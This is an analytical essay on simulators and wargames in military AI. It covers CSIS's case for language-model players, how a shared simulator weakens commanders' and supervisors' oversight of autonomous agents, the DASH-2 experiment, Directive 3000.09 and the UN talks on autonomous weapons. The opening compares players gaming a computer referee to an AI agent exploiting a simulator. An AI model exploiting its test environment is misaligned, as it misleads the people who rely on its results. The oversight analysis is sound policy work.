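Compton and colleagues argue that wargames provide insight into how people decide under pressure, not forecasts, and that expecting statistical precision from them is a mistake. The valuable part is what commanders say to each other after an event such as the sinking of a carrier. If a computer decides the outcome of every engagement, players may stop thinking about the enemy and start looking for ways to "beat the machine". They would then learn to defeat programmed behaviours, as an AI agent does when it exploits a simulator.

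The analysts would still allow computers in wargames. Models could calculate which sensors can detect which forces, since that is mostly physics, and AI could sort through notes and surveys after a game. The analysts also favour running common engagements in advance, such as a submarine against mines, and giving the referees a table of probabilities. The table is quick to use but can hide as much as a computer model.

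Human referees can distort a game too, as Millennium Challenge showed. Players can argue with a referee, but they can't rerun the referee's judgement with one assumption changed, as they can with a program. The case for human referees is therefore weaker when players can examine the program's assumptions, and stronger when those assumptions are secret or too numerous to follow.

CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* takes the opposing view that language models could make wargaming cheaper and more varied. It puts the price of a typical government wargame at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Senior officers rarely have a free day to play, and Chinese or Russian officials are even harder to recruit. Language models could stand in for all of them, letting an analyst run several games for the price of one. One of the three authors works for Scale AI, which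 leads the Thunderforge planning project and would benefit if the Pentagon took this advice.

Their case for using AI to write scenarios is stronger than their case for using it to simulate players. Designers tend to pick the worst terrain and the most frightening enemy, and a game that starts with China fully mobilised and American forces out of position will keep producing a Chinese victory. AI could easily write many different starting situations, which would resemble domain randomisation in agent training and have the same limit. The research cited on simulated players finds that synthetic answers can match those of many human groups. But the personas in the Taiwan Strait game made little difference, which is a reason to doubt that AI could convincingly play a Chinese general.

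CSIS agrees that games can't predict the future, and adds that most analysts can't either. Yet it hopes to learn from repeated games which combination of aims and forces brings "the best advantage". That requires more than insight, because the game must rank strategies correctly, which even small combat models can fail to do. Running many cheap games is more convincing as a way to find possibilities than to choose between them.

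Davis and Bracken (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, offer a way to use both methods. For conflicts between states with nuclear weapons and other advanced arms, they propose families of models, simulations and wargames that use AI in several roles. They say the AI should help players understand how an adversary might see the situation, including an adversary who is uncertain or mistaken. It should also allow for escalation to a catastrophe that no one wins, and for wars that someone does meaningfully win.

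A family of methods could have caught the problem of the merged Red columns. In a human wargame, a Blue player might attack the first column before the second arrived. Analysts could replay that battle in a detailed simulator to check whether the timing is realistic, then run a simple model thousands of times to see how long a delay Red could tolerate. Each method would compensate for a weakness in another. A family still can't correct an error that all its members share, and it costs more than a single model and needs analysts who understand all its parts. But it is the most sensible of these proposals because it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which method to trust.

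### Setting goals and approving tests

People control a military AI by setting its goals, approving the evidence from its tests, supervising it in use, and intervening when it goes wrong. A misleading simulator can weaken each of these controls without removing anyone's authority.

To set a sensible goal, a commander has to know what losses to expect. A commander choosing between taking a town in one day or three, for example, will want to know how many soldiers would die in each case. If the simulator predicts 20 more deaths for the faster attack, the commander may order it, but might not have done so if the prediction had been 200. The agent then pursues exactly the goal it was given. A simulator that doesn't model morale can also keep the commander from seeing a better goal, such as persuading the defenders to surrender.

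The official who approves the test evidence usually sees only a summary. More runs in the same simulator may add little, so the most useful thing the official can ask is what other evidence supports the result. An official who learned to fight in that simulator is less likely to ask this, because the agent's tactics will look familiar and the official may have won simulated battles with them.

This overlap is realistic, since both people and agents have trained in JCATS. Using one simulator for both lets people learn what the agent can do and practise working with it, but it also removes an independent check for the force.

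### Supervising and intervening

An invented example shows how large that effect could be. Suppose that errors in the simulator cause half of an agent's mistakes, and that a supervisor with an independent background notices 80% of both these and the agent's other mistakes. A supervisor who trained in the same simulator might still notice 80% of the other mistakes but only 20% of those the simulator caused, or 50% overall. Rehearsals in that simulator wouldn't reveal the drop, because the mistaken tactics it caused work there. Only the other mistakes would appear, and the supervisor is good at noticing those.

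The US Air Force tested a related form of teamwork in summer 2025 in DASH-2, a two-week experiment near Las Vegas in which crews matched aircraft and weapons to targets. Six company teams and one Air Force team watched crews do this work and then wrote AI software to help them. Crews with AI then competed against crews without it.

Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer who helped lead the work, told The War Zone that the software produced ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while the human operators produced three in 16 minutes. But not all of the software's plans were viable. To illustrate the kind of mistake, Claude described assigning an infrared-guided weapon to a target under cloud. A simulator that did not model weather would have scored that plan as a success.

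The eight seconds cover only the software's work. They leave out the time a person needs to find the bad plans. Checking all ten would use up the machine's lead if each took more than about 95 seconds:

$$\frac{960-8}{10}\approx 95$$

A crew could save time by stopping at the first good plan. If seven of the software's ten plans were unusable, it would still have supplied as many workable plans as the humans did. The War Zone doesn't report how many plans were unusable, who judged them, or by what standard. Judges who knew which plans came from a machine could have been harsher or more lenient with them, and judges who shared the software's assumptions could have missed the same clouds.

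An Air Force press release said the experiment proved that human-machine teaming "is no longer theoretical". The general was more cautious, blaming some of the mistakes on the short preparation time and expecting to need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future. The published figures support the general's caution better, because they show that the software was fast but provide little evidence on whether crews with AI made better decisions.

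Intervening is harder than supervising because the person has to make the right decision in time. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation which scouts detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, possibly among tanks that nobody approved as targets. A simulator in which formations always stay together prepares neither the drones nor the officer who can abort the attack for this situation.

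A person can also intervene wrongly. A pilot who saw Have Remy's agent bank right to turn left might have taken over, although the manoeuvre may have been a good one. Practice in a second simulator, or against officers playing an inventive enemy, would give supervisors some experience of both kinds of error. Supervisors can draw on real exercises and current intelligence, which the agents cannot, but this helps only if the system shows them something other than the agent's own view of the battle.

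### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on these questions is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. The Department of Defense says such weapons must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and must go through rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software. The directive bans no type of weapon, contrary to a common belief. Lawfare explains that it sets out when a system needs an additional senior review.

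That review is less of a barrier than it seems. The deputy secretary can waive most of it for "urgent military need", and Breaking Defense reported that no weapon had been required to undergo it as of 2019. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. It therefore seems not to cover software that only proposes plans, or an AI that referees a wargame, even if a commander used the results to choose targets.

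"Appropriate levels of human judgment" has no formal definition. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations defended this vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. The argument has some merit, since a system that shoots down incoming missiles can't wait for a long discussion. But a flexible standard depends on people knowing how the weapon will behave in a given place, and for situations too rare or dangerous to test, they learn this largely from simulation.

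The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days of 5 June (by 3 September) and yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system was not intended for. Thousands of runs in one simulator can support a claim of reliability under that simulator's conditions, but they provide little evidence of robustness. The memorandum also calls for standard testing methods within 120 days and, if money is available, an AI test range.

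Congress may define what human judgement means. In 2026 a Senate panel approved a proposal to write the requirement for human judgement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. These rules would considerably strengthen supervision and intervention. The records would help investigators see what a weapon did, but to find out why, they would also need to know which simulator it was trained in.

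The Pentagon is setting up a new command for drones and other autonomous systems without waiting for these definitions. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, but they don't agree on what human control of these weapons should involve. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", NATO requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states jointly called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025.

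Most governments want firmer rules on autonomous weapons. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October 2026. But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The United States prefers voluntary norms, and Russia argues that existing law already covers these weapons.

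The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the final night, the draft still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold favours a treaty and calls the outcome non-committal.

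Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Both reactions are reasonable, since the experts have a text to write but any state can still prevent it from becoming law.

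The mandate, as Løvold and Jurist describe it, sets no standard for testing, predictability or human judgement. A rule requiring meaningful human control would be a start, but a commander could follow it in good faith and still approve a weapon based on misleading simulator results. The experts could reduce that risk by asking states to test each weapon against conditions and opponents absent from its training. If both timetables hold, the new American command will be operating before the experts finish.
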